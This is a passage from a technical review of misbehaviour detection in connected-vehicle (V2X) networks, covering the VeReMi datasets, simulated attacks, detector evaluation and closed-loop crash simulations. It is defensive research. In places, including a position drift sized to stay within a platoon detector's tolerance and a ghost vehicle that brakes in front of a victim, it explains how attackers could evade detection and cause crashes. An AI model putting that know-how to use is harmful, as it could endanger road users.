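The 2018 tests used four plausibility checks, each with several thresholds. The distance check flags positions beyond a set distance from the receiver (100 to 800 metres). The speed check described earlier allows a mismatch of 2.5 to 25 m/s. The movement check flags a car that has moved less than a minimum distance (1 to 25 metres), and the appearance check flags an unknown car that first appears close by. The appearance check performed poorly against almost every attack. The table summarises the other three.

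| Attack | False position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same point in every message | Distance limit and movement check work well in light traffic; speed check is poor |
| Constant offset | 250 m from the true position along one axis, 150 m along the other | Speed and movement checks are no better than guessing |
| Random | Anywhere in the simulated area | Distance limit and speed check work well; movement check never detects it |
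| Random offset | Up to 300 m from the true position along each axis | Speed check works surprisingly well; movement check never detects it |
| Eventual stop | Normal at first, then frozen | Movement check works best, in dense traffic |

The probability of the "eventual" stop grows by 2.5 percentage points with each position update. There are ten updates a second, so it reaches 100% within four seconds. A detector therefore has almost no time to observe this attacker behaving honestly.

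How often cars send messages also affects the results. If a car brakes at 6 m/s² for the full second between two messages, the distance it covers implies a speed 3 m/s higher than the one it reports in the second message. This difference exceeds the speed check's strictest threshold, so the check flags an honest car. If the car sent a message every 0.3 seconds, as European cars often do in towns, the difference would be only 0.9 m/s. Some of the false alarms in the 2018 results therefore come from the simulation's slow message rate and might not occur on a real road.

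Van der Heijden and colleagues also measured whether a detector's errors are spread evenly across receivers. They used the Gini index, a measure of income inequality in economics, which is 0 when every receiver has the same error rate. When the distance limit was tested against the constant position attack, the misses were very uneven, because the check accepts the false position when the receiver is near it. Those receivers are also the cars most likely to react, and an average over all receivers would hide the check's failure to protect them.

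### What changed in 2020 and 2026

*VeReMi Extension* (Kamel, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) added sensor errors, so honest cars also report slightly wrong positions and a detector can no longer treat every small inconsistency as an attack. The project's description lists 18 kinds of misbehaviour, including false speeds, delayed and replayed messages, flooding, and Sybil attacks that imitate a traffic jam. It separates malfunctions from attacks, although the messages can look the same. Van der Heijden and colleagues had already remarked that their random attacker resembled a broken satellite receiver more than a deliberate attacker.

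In 2026, Hermann, Remmers and colleagues released VeReMi NextGen, which moves the traffic to Ingolstadt and adds motorways. Its drivers are normal, cautious or aggressive, so hard braking is no longer unusual among honest cars. Six of its 15 attacks are new, including feigned braking, a reversed heading and a reported speed of zero.

| | *VeReMi* (2018) | Extension (2020) | NextGen (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
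| Kinds of misbehaviour | 5 | 18 | 15 |
| Share of attackers | 10%, 20% or 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Sensor errors | No | Yes | Yes |
| Radio signal strength recorded | Yes | No | No |
| Fixed training and test sets | No | No | Yes |

According to *Datasets*, the VeReMi project's overview page, the attacks in NextGen are harder to detect than those in the Extension, which is a reason to be cautious about high scores on the older data. It is unclear whether the difficulty comes from better-disguised attackers or more varied honest drivers, because the city, the drivers and the attacks all changed at once.

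NextGen simulated honest traffic once, recorded all the received messages, and added the attacks to the recording with a script. Anyone can add another attack without repeating the computationally demanding radio simulation, and every attack can use the same traffic. However, the recording doesn't include the effects of an attack on the radio channel. A real flood of messages would cause collisions in which some honest messages are lost, but those messages remain in the recording unless the script also removes them. A high detection rate for flooding in such data may therefore be optimistic.

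None of the three datasets can be used to test a detector that recognises a Sybil attack by using signal strength to tell that the messages all come from one radio. Only the 2018 dataset records signal strength, and it has no Sybil attacks.

The labels also contain an assumption about the attacker. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) labelled a message as an attack whenever it differed from the ground truth. In data with sensor errors, this rule could label honest messages as attacks, since an honest car's position is never exactly right. NextGen instead uses a significance threshold and labels smaller deviations as legitimate. An attacker who multiplies a car's acceleration while the car is cruising at a steady speed changes almost nothing, and it would be unfair to penalise a detector for missing that. But messages from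 an attacker who deliberately stays below the threshold are also labelled legitimate, so a detector that flags them would be marked down for a false alarm.

All three datasets consist of status messages. *Synthetic Collective Perception Message Dataset Derived from BurST-ADMA* (Yüce, 2026) provides a dataset of shared-perception messages intended for graph neural networks and models that take tabular input.

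### F2MD and VASP

Researchers can generate attacks that are missing from a dataset. *Simulation Framework for Misbehavior Detection in Vehicular Networks* (Kamel, Ansari and colleagues, 2020) introduced F2MD, the software behind the Extension. F2MD simulates the whole chain of detection. It checks each message, uses rules or a trained model to determine whether the sender is suspicious, and sends reports to a central authority, which investigates them. It can also simulate pseudonym changes.

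VASP, by Ansari and colleagues, focuses on attacks and includes 68 of them. Most combine a message field, such as speed or heading, with a way of falsifying it: a constant value, a constant offset, random values, or values that are far too high or low. Others target the emergency-brake and intersection warnings. In one attack, a ghost vehicle appears at the edge of the victim's radio range, approaches plausibly to earn the victim's trust, and then brakes in front of it.

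Ansari and colleagues declare their attacker to be an insider, active and local, and either malicious or rational. They don't say what the attacker knows about the detector. The three criteria behind their risk ratings have these levels:

- Reproducibility is high if the attack is easy to repeat and low if it is complex or expensive.
- Impact is high if the attack can cause an accident, medium if it can cause something like a traffic jam, and low if the harm is minor.
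- Stealth is high if the attack is unknown and low if the broadcasts themselves give it away.

At a junction, for example, understating the car's speed is high-risk, while overstating it is medium-risk because that mainly makes other drivers cautious. Some of the stealth ratings are doubtful. Ansari and colleagues rate a constant offset as easy to detect, but in the 2018 tests two of the four checks detected it no better than chance.

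They then compared three sets of detectors, counting an attack as well detected if the best detector's precision, recall and F1 score were all at least 0.8. VASP's own detectors met this standard for 37 of the 68 attacks, F2MD's for 11, and those from the 2018 *VeReMi* paper for two.

These numbers are weak evidence that the older detectors are worse. Ansari and colleagues translated the older detectors' published results instead of running them on the new attacks, and the 2018 paper had tested only five attacks. Its detectors are reported to perform poorly on 65 attacks, but at least 63 of those had never been tried on them. Some of VASP's detectors, however, were designed specifically for VASP's attacks. Choosing the best detector for each attack also overstates practical performance, because the attack isn't known in advance. A receiver would have to run several detectors at once and deal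 with false alarms from all of them.

The 68 attacks are also less varied than they sound, since 18 falsify only the car's length or width. Ansari and colleagues rate all 18 as low-risk. VASP's detectors caught 37 attacks well, and 15 of those were from this group. A detector could therefore reach a respectable total by spotting cars of an impossible size, so a reviewer should ask for results by attack and by risk.

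### Attackers who are brief or careful

Ansari and colleagues distinguish attackers from broken equipment by assuming that "faults are transient but attacks are persistent, deliberate, and obvious". This assumption lets a detector ignore a single strange message and report a sender only after many, but it excludes several kinds of attacker.

Some attackers need very little time. A driver who wants an empty lane for speeding may need only a few false warnings, and a false emergency-braking message succeeds once the car behind brakes. Suppose a receiver reports a sender when at least five of the last ten messages look false. At ten messages a second, it will take at most a second to report an attacker who falsifies every message, but it will never report one who falsifies one message in ten, however good the underlying check is.

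VASP can simulate this behaviour with its sporadic setting, in which an attacker falsifies messages at random moments and sends genuine ones in between. In its persistent setting, the attacker falsifies every message. According to Ansari and colleagues, *VeReMi* and F2MD offered only persistent attacks. VASP's users may still not choose the harder sporadic setting. In *MisbehaviorX*, Shahriar used VASP to build a public dataset with all 68 attacks, but every attacker is persistent. Random timing is also only a first step towards realism, because a real attacker would pick the moment when a false message does the most damage.

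The assumption also excludes attackers who persist without being obvious, such as one who lets a reported position drift slowly away from the true one. *Cooperative misbehavior detection algorithm* (Gambigliani Zoccoli, Trabucco and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious attack called SixPack, in which the attacker's messages report emergency braking while the real car drives on. Later messages show the imaginary car gradually catching up with the real one. The reported position, speed and acceleration look realistic throughout, so F2MD's checks, which use only the messages, cannot detect the attack. The paper proposes comparing the messages with images from cameras at traffic lights.

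Many faults are not transient, so a detector that treats persistence as proof of malicious intent would first report honest drivers whose cars have such faults. In the Tampa field trials, for example, negative elevations appeared in nearly every message. A badly calibrated speed sensor is also wrong on every trip until somebody repairs it.

### Learning the simulator's habits

A detector can learn any pattern that separates the two labels, even one unrelated to lying. In *VeReMi*, the constant attacker always reports the same coordinates, x = 5560 and y = 5820. A model that receives raw coordinates can get an excellent score by memorising that point, but would then miss an attacker who chose a different one. The random attacker picks points from a rectangle that is mostly not road, so a model could learn the street map of one part of Luxembourg instead of how cars move.

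The sender's identity is another shortcut a model can learn. *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* uses six message fields, including the sender's pseudonym and the time. A detector needs the pseudonym to group one car's messages, but if the pseudonym is also a model input, the model can learn which pseudonyms belong to attackers. Splitting the messages at random into training and test sets makes this worse, because the same attacker then appears in both, often with two nearly identical messages sent a second apart.

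*On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* showed a similar problem with detectors inside the car, where decision trees learned quirks of popular datasets. One easy check for V2X data is to train a simple model on a single suspicious input, such as the raw position or the time of day. If the model scores well, the dataset leaks the labels through that input.

NextGen removes some of these shortcuts. Its test messages come from a different part of Ingolstadt than its training messages, so memorising streets should not help. But all 15 attacks appear in the training, validation and test sets, so a high score on the fixed split shows that a detector works in a new place without showing whether it can recognise a new attack.

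To test whether a detector catches new attacks, an experimenter has to leave some attacks out of the training data. The 2024 paper on knowledge transfer includes such a test, using unseen misbehaviour of a similar type. This is a fairly easy test, since a detector that can spot random positions may well spot random offsets too. Leaving out a whole family, such as every attack on position, makes the test harder. Experimenters can also make useful tests by changing the parameters, for example training on an offset of 250 metres and testing on 5 metres, or by testing on a second simulator or city. Honest traffic also needs to vary between training and testing, because a detector trained on polite simulated drivers may raise alarms about honest drivers who are merely impatient.

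Many evaluations still don't go this far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, from September 2026, takes its misbehaving cars from the VeReMi data and uses five fixed patterns, three of which date from 2018. In *Generation of Tailored and Confined Datasets for IDS Evaluation in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hutzelmann, Mauksch and colleagues object to collecting a dataset once, independently of the detector under test. They propose searching for the samples that are hardest for each detector.

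### How many alarms are right

In the 2018 tests with 30% attackers, the movement check had a precision of 0.3 against the constant offset at every threshold, and the speed check behaved much the same. A detector that flagged messages at random would also be right 30% of the time, simply because 30% of the senders were lying. Precision therefore depends on the share of attackers as well as on the detector:

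> share of alarms that are right = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Here *d* is the share of attackers the detector catches, *f* is the share of honest senders it flags, and *p* is the share of senders who attack. The table gives results for 100,000 senders and a detector that catches 95% of attackers and flags 1% of honest senders.

| Attackers | Attackers caught | Honest senders flagged | Alarms that are right |
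|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 (30%) | 28,500 | 700 | 97.6% |
| 20,000 (20%) | 19,000 | 800 | 96.0% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 950 | 990 | 49.0% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

Every row uses the same detector. At NextGen's attacker share, about 96% of its alarms are correct. If one sender in a thousand attacks, only about 9% are correct, and the rest flag honest senders. For 90% of alarms to be correct at that lower share, the detector would have to flag only about 0.01% of honest senders, a hundredth of the original rate.

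Nobody knows the true share of attackers on the road, though it is surely far below 20%. Researchers have good reason to simulate a higher share than the real one. At 0.1%, only about half of the rush-hour runs in *VeReMi*, with about 500 cars each, would contain an attacker. The training data can keep its high share as long as researchers report *d* and *f* separately, so that readers can calculate precision for a more realistic share. Researchers should also say whether they count senders or messages. In *VeReMi_Extension*, a labelled version of the 2020 data with about 3.2 million records, only 59.5% of the records are normal, although 70% of the cars are honest. Flooding attackers probably account for much of the difference, because they send more messages than anyone else.

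Waiting for a second alarm before accusing a sender can help a great deal, but only if false alarms are independent. If they are, the chance of flagging an honest sender twice is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, and the chance of catching an attacker twice is about 90%. If 0.1% of senders are attackers, 90% of the accusations would then be right. But if the false alarms come from cars with faulty sensors, the second message contains the same error as the first, and precision stays near 9%.

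For the same reason, a large number of messages can give false confidence in a low false-alarm rate. The honest part of MisbehaviorX has 1,018,098 messages, but they come from only 475 vehicles. If a detector accused none of the 475, it could still wrongly accuse up to about 0.6% of honest cars, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, if one car in a thousand were an attacker and the detector caught 95% of attackers, only about one accusation in seven would be right.

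## Simulating how vehicles react to an attack

A detector that misses 2% of false messages may prevent every crash or hardly any, depending on which messages it misses and what the receiving cars do with them. Finding out requires a closed-loop simulation, in which cars react to false messages as the simulation runs.

### One turn of the loop

The framework that Gaber and colleagues built in 2026 repeats six steps:

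1. Traffic. SUMO moves every car forward by 0.1 seconds.
2. Message. When a status message is due, the car's software fills it with the car's true position, speed and heading.
3. Attack. If the sender is an attacker, its attack profile (one configured attack with its settings and active period) changes the message, suppresses it or adds others.
4. Radio. The network simulator ns-3 works out which cars receive the message.
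5. Decision. Three applications in the receiving car can ask for a new speed. One follows the car ahead, one reacts to reports of emergency braking, and one looks for conflicts at intersections. If they disagree, emergency braking takes priority, followed by intersections.
6. Command. The framework sends the chosen speed to SUMO through a control interface called TraCI, and the next turn starts from the new traffic state.

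A false message has no effect if it is lost in the radio step. VaN3Twin, the platform underneath this framework, can calculate how radio waves bounce off buildings and how other vehicles block them. In *VaN3Twin*, Pegurri, Gasco and colleagues (2025) compared its results with measurements on real roads. In the countryside, its results differed from the measurements 50% less than those of existing simulators, and in a city over 70% less. This comparison supports only the radio step, and nobody has checked in the same way whether the three receiving applications behave like those in production cars.

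In one sequence from the framework, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating at 1.9 m/s². Car A, which was honest, responded by setting a target speed of 1.16 m/s and moving off. Its next status message truthfully reported this movement. Car B, also honest and stationary, received that message 0.95 seconds after the attacker's report, set a target speed of 2.79 m/s and moved off too. A script that edits recorded messages, like the one behind VeReMi NextGen, could not have produced this effect, because car A would have stayed where it was and had no movement to report. A misbehaviour detector in car B would not have flagged car A's message, since it was true.

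Traffic that cannot react also causes crashes of its own. *AETHER* (2026), a test environment for driving software, ran the same scenes once with other cars repeating recorded movements and once with cars that react. Over 656 pairs of runs, the rate of collisions that were not the tested car's fault was 0.28 lower with reactive traffic. Of 200 such collisions with replayed cars, 98% were rear-end collisions in which the replayed car drove into the tested car, and the tested car had braked hard shortly before only 6% of the 200. An attack that makes a car brake for no reason would therefore look much more dangerous in replayed traffic than it is.

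### One lying car in a platoon of eight

In *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2017), van der Heijden and colleagues simulated a platoon of eight cars in Plexe, an open-source platoon simulator. The attacker was an insider in the fourth car who tried to cause either a crash or instability, in which the gaps between the cars swing instead of settling. The leader sped up and slowed down in a regular wave, and the attacks started at different points in it because false data that is harmless while the platoon is slowing down may cause a crash while it is speeding up.

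One attack jams the radio. The other three each falsify a single value (position, speed or acceleration) in otherwise normal messages. The false position starts out correct and moves away from the true position at a steady rate. The false acceleration values include −30 m/s², the impossible braking in Kargl's example.

The experiment compares three controllers, the programs that set each car's acceleration:

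- The PATH controller, from a Californian research programme, keeps a fixed distance. It uses the speed and acceleration that the leader and the car ahead broadcast, and measures the gap with radar.
- The Ploeg controller keeps a fixed time gap and listens only to the car ahead.
- The consensus controller works out where a car should be from the positions and speeds that other platoon members broadcast.

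False positions caused crashes only with the consensus controller. A car that measures the gap with its own radar does not rely on the position in the message. The attacker's access and capability were the same in all three cases, so an attacker model has to include the victim's controller to predict whether the attack works.

The attacker's place in the platoon matters for the same reason. An attacker in the fourth car directly misleads only the fifth under the Ploeg controller, whereas one in the leading car would mislead all seven followers at once under the PATH controller. Results for an insider farther back may therefore understate what one in the lead could do.

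Misleading a following vehicle for a few seconds can be enough to cause a crash. If it accelerates 2 m/s² harder than the car ahead, it closes a 5-metre gap in 2.2 seconds and hits that car at a relative speed of 4.5 m/s. Van der Heijden and colleagues looked only at the first collision in each run, so their results don't show how many cars a pile-up would involve. Instability should be measured separately, for example by the largest departure from the intended gap, because the gaps in a platoon can vary widely without a collision.

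Each setting was repeated five times. Five runs are plenty when the controller ignores the falsified value, but not many when the outcome depends on chance. For example, an attack that causes a crash in 45% of runs has a 5% chance of causing none in five.

The extreme values give a rough upper bound on the damage, because a platoon that survives a neighbour's claim to brake at 30 m/s² is unlikely to do worse when the claim is 8 m/s². But such extreme claims are easy to detect, as van der Heijden and colleagues acknowledge. The range check that Andrade Salazar and colleagues used, with a limit of 10.12 m/s², would reject the first false message.

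A careful attacker could instead lower the reported acceleration to −8 m/s² over one second, in steps of 0.8 m/s² per message, and adjust the reported speed to match. Each message would then be physically possible. The victim might respond almost as strongly as it does to −30 m/s², because its own brakes limit how hard it can slow down, or much less strongly, if its controller reacts in proportion to the reported value. Runs with impossible values can't show which response would occur, so a defender who already has a range check needs a second set of runs using only messages that would pass it.

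### An hour of city traffic with 374 attackers

Gaber and colleagues tested far more attacks, with 76 profiles in nine groups. They simulated one hour of traffic in a Luxembourg scenario with 1,870 vehicles. Of these, 374 are attackers and 150 are honest cars that react to messages. The remaining cars send messages but follow SUMO's normal driving behaviour. They ran the hour eleven times: once without attacks, once with each group, and once with all the groups together.

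The table gives the number of collisions in each run. A collision counts as linked to the attack if at least one of the cars was following a speed command based on an attacked message when they collided. The last column gives the difference from the run without attacks, in standard errors.

| Attacks | Collisions | Linked to attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 0 | – |
| Speed | 105 | 17 | +3.0 |
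| False identities and ghost vehicles | 76 | 7 | +0.8 |
| Heading | 75 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Position | 74 | 1 | +0.7 |
| Vehicle dimensions | 66 | 0 | 0 |
| All groups together | 66 | 7 | 0 |
| Flooding | 65 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Acceleration | 62 | 3 | −0.4 |
| Replay | 61 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Aimed at safety applications | 60 | 1 | −0.5 |

The standard errors are not in the paper. They follow from treating collisions as independent random events, in which case the variance of a count is about equal to the count itself:

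> difference in standard errors = (attack − no attack) / √(attack + no attack)
>
> speed: (105 − 66) / √(105 + 66) = 39 / 13.1 = 3.0
>
> false identities: (76 − 66) / √(76 + 66) = 10 / 11.9 = 0.8

A difference of three standard errors is unlikely to be luck, even with ten comparisons, where the chance of at least one such result is about 3%. Two runs without any attack would often differ by less than one standard error. The heading attacks, for example, came with nine more collisions, none of them linked to an attacked message. Excluding the speed attacks, the other nine attack runs had between 60 and 76 collisions, a range no wider than chance alone would produce.

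The speed attacks therefore probably caused crashes, such as the one in which a stationary car reported 166 km/h. But the 17 linked collisions account for less than half of the increase of 39. The rest may be due to indirect effects, like the one on car B, or to chance. Gaber and colleagues also point out that the link doesn't prove cause, because a car under a false command might have crashed anyway.

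Near-collisions are more frequent than collisions, so they give somewhat more information. Gaber and colleagues counted encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds and found 794 without an attack, 861 with false vehicle dimensions and 859 with all the groups together. These increases of about 8% are 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence of an effect at best.

The run with all the groups together had the same number of attackers as the others, so it was not necessarily the most severe test. If the researchers spread the profiles evenly, only about 34 of the 374 attackers falsified their speed in that run. An effect of 39 extra collisions would shrink to three or four if it were proportional to the number of attackers, which is too few to detect in a single count. The experiments barely tested false emergency-braking messages. In the run aimed at safety applications, the emergency-brake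 application contributed only five speed commands based on attacked messages.

### How the design affects the count

The run without attacks had 66 collisions in an hour, or one for every 28 vehicles, which is unrealistically high for a city. SUMO normally keeps cars from colliding. A program can command a car's speed through TraCI, but SUMO still limits it to a speed that is safe behind the car ahead. According to the SUMO manual, creating collisions this way requires disabling the safety checks. With all the checks off, a car drives at the commanded speed regardless of obstacles or right of way, according to a reply on the sumo-user mailing list (2020).

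The reacting cars drove without the safe-speed check whenever a command was active, as if they had no radar and an inattentive driver. This, together with status messages that arrived only once a second, probably caused most of the 66 collisions. The increase to 105 shows the effect of false speeds on cars that trust messages completely. With the check on, the same attacks might cause needless stops and delays but few crashes. Running the simulation both with and without the check would give a range of outcomes, and adding a simulated radar that sometimes fails would make the cars more realistic.

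A safer receiving application would also make the counts more informative. If the run without attacks had only 5 collisions, an increase of 39 would be 5.6 standard errors instead of 3.

Message signatures were off as well. This hardly matters when an insider sends false speeds, but it removes the limit that certificates put on false identities. Notaro (2023), in *Simulating Malicious Attacks on VANETs for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated attacks with and without the European security functions and found that Sybil attacks were still possible under certain conditions. Notaro also tested a commercial V2X unit, which processed messages with expired timestamps. A simulator that implements the standard perfectly would have rejected those messages, so a simulated car with signatures switched on can also be safer than a real one.

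The design also gives the attacker some knowledge of future traffic. Certain profiles need an opportunity, such as a junction ahead of the attacker or a victim within radio range. Gaber and colleagues found these opportunities in the run without attacks and assigned the profiles accordingly. A real driver knows which junctions lie ahead, but not which cars will receive a message there 20 minutes from now. Assigning profiles this way is reasonable for checking that every profile works, which was one of their aims, but it would inflate an estimate of how often an attack succeeds.

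### Why one run of each attack is too few

Simulators use a number called a seed to generate their random choices, so two runs with the same seed and settings are identical. Gaber and colleagues kept the seeds fixed, which gave every run the same routes, attackers and reacting cars. This makes the comparison fair at the start, but once a single car brakes at a different moment, it meets different cars at the next junction, and the two runs become increasingly different. A different seed might also have changed the number of collisions without an attack, for example to 55 or 80.

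The calculation of three standard errors also assumes that collisions are independent, and they may not be. One crash can block a lane and lead to others. If collisions came in groups of three, the standard error would be √3 times as large, and the speed attacks would be only 1.7 standard errors above the run without attacks. The shared starting conditions could instead make the true error smaller than calculated. One run per attack is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

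The remedy is to run each seed twice, with and without the attack, and subtract one count from the other. The spread of these differences over many seeds shows how much of the effect could be chance, without assuming independence within a run. *AETHER* pairs its runs this way and resamples the scenes to calculate 95% intervals. With reactive traffic, collisions that were the tested car's own fault rose by 0.04, and the rise appeared for all four driving systems. However, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.10, which includes zero, so the rise could be due to chance.

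Gaber and colleagues report three to four hours of computing per run, so running all eleven cases with ten seeds each would take 330 to 440 hours. The runs don't depend on each other, so several computers could run them in parallel. Someone with less computing power could repeat only the speed attacks and the run without attacks.

Repeating a simulation with more random seeds does not replace testing more scenarios. *Task-Oriented Semantic Communication for Hazard Warning and Remote Operation* (2026) tested hazard warnings between platoons in 7,290 simulated runs, of which 72 ended in a collision. The settings alone determined which runs these were, since every group of settings that the analysis identified had a collision rate of either 0% or 100%. The collisions probably occurred when two platoons drove 50 metres apart at 120 km/h. An experimenter who repeated one combination of settings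 a thousand times would therefore have concluded either that the warnings always work or that they never work.

### A twin that knows the truth

*LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds the cause of a crash more directly by simulating two cars with the same route, software and seed. One acts on received messages, and the other, a "shadow" car, acts on the true state of the traffic. The method attributes a failure to communication only if the first car fails and the shadow doesn't. If both fail, the traffic situation itself was unsafe. In 100 scenes with normal traffic and no faults, the method correctly attributed no failures to communication.

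The tool injects faults such as lost, delayed or incorrect messages, but the same comparison would work for an attack. For the speed attacks, it could have shown which of the 17 linked collisions the false message caused and which would have happened anyway.

An attack experiment would need a different twin, however, one that receives the same messages over the same radio with only the false content removed. Comparing an attacked car with a perfectly informed one would make the effects of ordinary delays and gaps in the data look like effects of the attack. Even without faults, the shadow often kept a larger distance from other vehicles than the car that relied on messages. Among 79 scenes with a measurable gap, the difference was more than half a metre in 33, with a median of 8.5 metres.

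The shadow also has no physical presence, so other cars don't react to it. It can show that a false message made car A move off, but not that car A's movement then made car B move off. To show the effect on car B, the experimenter needs a complete second run with the same seeds as the first.

### Detectors that run during the simulation

Gaber and colleagues left misbehaviour detection for later work, but researchers in Brescia have already tested it in a closed loop. In *An On-Line Misbehavior Detection Framework for Vehicular Networks*, Franceschini, Ghiro and Lo Cigno connected a learned detector to Plexe so that it classified messages while the platoon was driving. The detector, a neural network, takes five consecutive messages from one sender as input. It was trained on eight kinds of misbehaviour from VeReMi Extension, which has city traffic and one message a second, and was then tested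 on them on a motorway with ten messages a second. Attackers in the training data lie from the start, but those in the platoon begin partway through, so the detector also received groups that mixed true and false messages.

When the detector raises an alarm, the car warns its neighbours, drops back and then relies on its own sensors. In one example, the gaps grew from about 15 metres to 35 over 23 seconds. Franceschini and colleagues ran 19,200 simulations, half of them without this response, using 4, 8 or 16 cars and repeating each setting 100 times. The response reduced the share of runs with a collision from 58% to 2%. The detector typically took about 0.25 seconds to raise the alarm.

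The 2% is an average over eight attacks, and all the detector's misses came from one of them, the replay attack. In this attack, the attacker repeats messages received earlier from another car, so each message describes motion that really happened. The detector missed about 15% of replay attacks or caught them too late. False speeds never caused a collision, even without a defence, so detecting them prevented no crashes in this platoon. Scoring the detector on recorded messages would have given it the same credit for detecting a false speed as for detecting a false position.

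The detector raised no false alarms, but the test made them easy to avoid. The leader's speed varied by 5 km/h around 100 km/h in a ten-second cycle, so it never braked harder than about 0.9 m/s². An honest car that brakes hard for a deer might look quite different to a detector. A false alarm would then break up the platoon just when messages between the cars matter most.

In *Physics Joins AI*, Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues combined a smaller network with fixed physical rules and checked every message instead of every fifth. Reaction time fell to about 0.1 seconds. In a platoon of four, three attacks (a constant position, random positions and the eventual stop) caused a collision in every run without the defence and in none with it. However, zero collisions in 100 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. Adding nine other cars around the platoon made no visible difference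 to the results. Replay attacks still caused some collisions despite the defence.

These platoons used the Ploeg controller, but in 2017 false positions did not cause crashes with that controller. The difference probably comes from how the cars get the distance to the car ahead. In the newer experiments, the cars switch to radar only after an alarm, so until then they apparently calculate the gap from broadcast positions. The fall from 100% to 0% therefore applies to cars that ignore their own radar until the detector raises an alarm. A platoon that used radar from the start might not need the detector for these attacks.

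Both studies tested the detector on the same eight kinds of misbehaviour it was trained on, and neither included an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker could exploit the emergency response, because cars repeat any warning they receive. An insider who wants to break up a platoon might only have to send a false warning.

An attacker who wants to cause a crash could make the reported position drift within the rules' tolerance. Ghiro and colleagues predict each position from the previous message and treat an error of up to 20% of the expected movement as fully plausible. At 100 km/h and ten messages a second, this tolerance is 0.56 metres per message. A forward drift of 0.5 metres per message would put the position 15 metres off after three seconds, which is the whole gap between two cars. The drift would satisfy the rules, and the formula that combines their result with the neural network's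 would let the network override them only if its confidence were 100%.

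## Letting a search procedure play the attacker

To find the drift that would slip past the platoon detector, someone had to read its formula and work out what it tolerates. A search algorithm can look for such weaknesses automatically. The experimenter supplies a goal and limits, which are *L* and *A* in the optimisation formula, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Propose an attack within the limits, such as a series of accelerations for one car.
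2. Simulate the traffic, including the victim's reaction.
3. Score the run by how close it came to the goal, for example by the shortest time to collision.
4. Revise the attack, keeping what scored well, and try again.

A fixed attack profile tests only attacks its author thought of, while a search can find new ones. However, the search will also exploit anything the limits allow by mistake. The score that guides it has to change gradually. If the score records only "crash" or "no crash", nearly all early attempts score the same, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing which ones to build on.

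### Access and computing time

Gradient methods need the gradient of the score, which most driving software does not let anyone calculate. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* with a system called STRIVE. They trained a neural network to predict traffic and used it to imitate the car's path planner. STRIVE calculates the gradient from the imitation and runs the real planner at every step to keep the imitation accurate.

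Evolutionary search alters and recombines the best attacks found so far. It needs only a score for each attack, but a more detailed score makes it much faster. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) calculate the score from values inside the planner's running code.

In reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns a policy that chooses the attacker's next move based on the current situation. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used reinforcement learning to control pedestrians in front of a simulated car.

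| Method | Access needed | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Rempe and colleagues) | The planner's output and a trained imitation of it | 6 to 7 minutes for a scene with ten road users |
| Evolutionary (Wan and colleagues) | The planner's source code | 1 to 165 seconds per flaw, 46 on average |
| Reinforcement learning (Koren and colleagues) | A simulator that reports positions and speeds | 800,000 to 1 million simulation steps per scenario |

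The reported amounts of computation come from different tasks, so they do not show which method is fastest. Koren and colleagues compared two methods on the same task and reported that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps of a tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves. That is true in two of their three scenarios, but in the third, reinforcement learning needed 43%. They also multiplied the tree-search figures by 100 to allow for repeated runs. Their learned attacker had to train again for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) set out to solve this problem in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*.

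### Hostile driving within the traffic rules

Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for ways to make a self-driving car crash by driving near it. The attacker knows which software the victim runs and can measure its speed and relative position. The attacker also wants to stay unhurt and avoid blame, so the search has seven limits:

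- Obey traffic signals and signs, including speed limits.
- Drive on the correct side of the road.
- Never brake and accelerate at the same time.
- Use less than 60% of full throttle, braking or steering.
- Do not hit other traffic.
- Keep a safe distance when following.
- Keep a safe distance when changing lane.

At each step, the program tries several commands for the attacker's car, rewinds the simulation after each one, and keeps the command that brings the victim closest to breaking a safety rule. The researchers tested the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot and Autoware in the CARLA driving simulator. The search succeeded in 219 of 2,000 tests against openpilot and 122 of 5,000 against Autoware. About 73% of these successes ended in a collision. In most of the others, the victim left its lane without hitting anything.

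In one attack on Autoware, the attacker starts to move into the victim's lane just before reaching a stationary police car, then steers away again. Autoware predicts that the attacker will turn right. As the attacker passes the police car, Autoware transfers this prediction to the police car. The victim then drives into the police car because Autoware predicts that it will move out of the way.

The researchers grouped the successful attacks into 28 manoeuvres. They attributed 13 to a blocked view, ten to perception errors and five to planning errors. At least one planning error had a simple fix. A setting for slowing down behind obstacles was zero by default, and the same attack failed when the researchers changed it to 3.

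Lawful driving without guidance from the score also caused failures in 16 of 700 tests, which is 2.3%, although the paper reports 1.4%. The guided search succeeded in about 5% of comparable tests, so it roughly doubled the rate if the count of 16 is correct. A test against Autoware took about nine minutes on average, so at a success rate of 2.4%, each successful attack took about six hours of computing.

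A human driver would find these attacks hard to repeat. When Song and colleagues added random errors of up to 5% to the attacker's commands, only about a quarter of the attempts worked. But the attacker breaks no traffic rule and can try again. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in four attempts would be 68%.

The crash counts are probably too high for real cars, because the simulated victims had no automatic emergency braking. An attentive driver might also prevent some of the crashes with openpilot.

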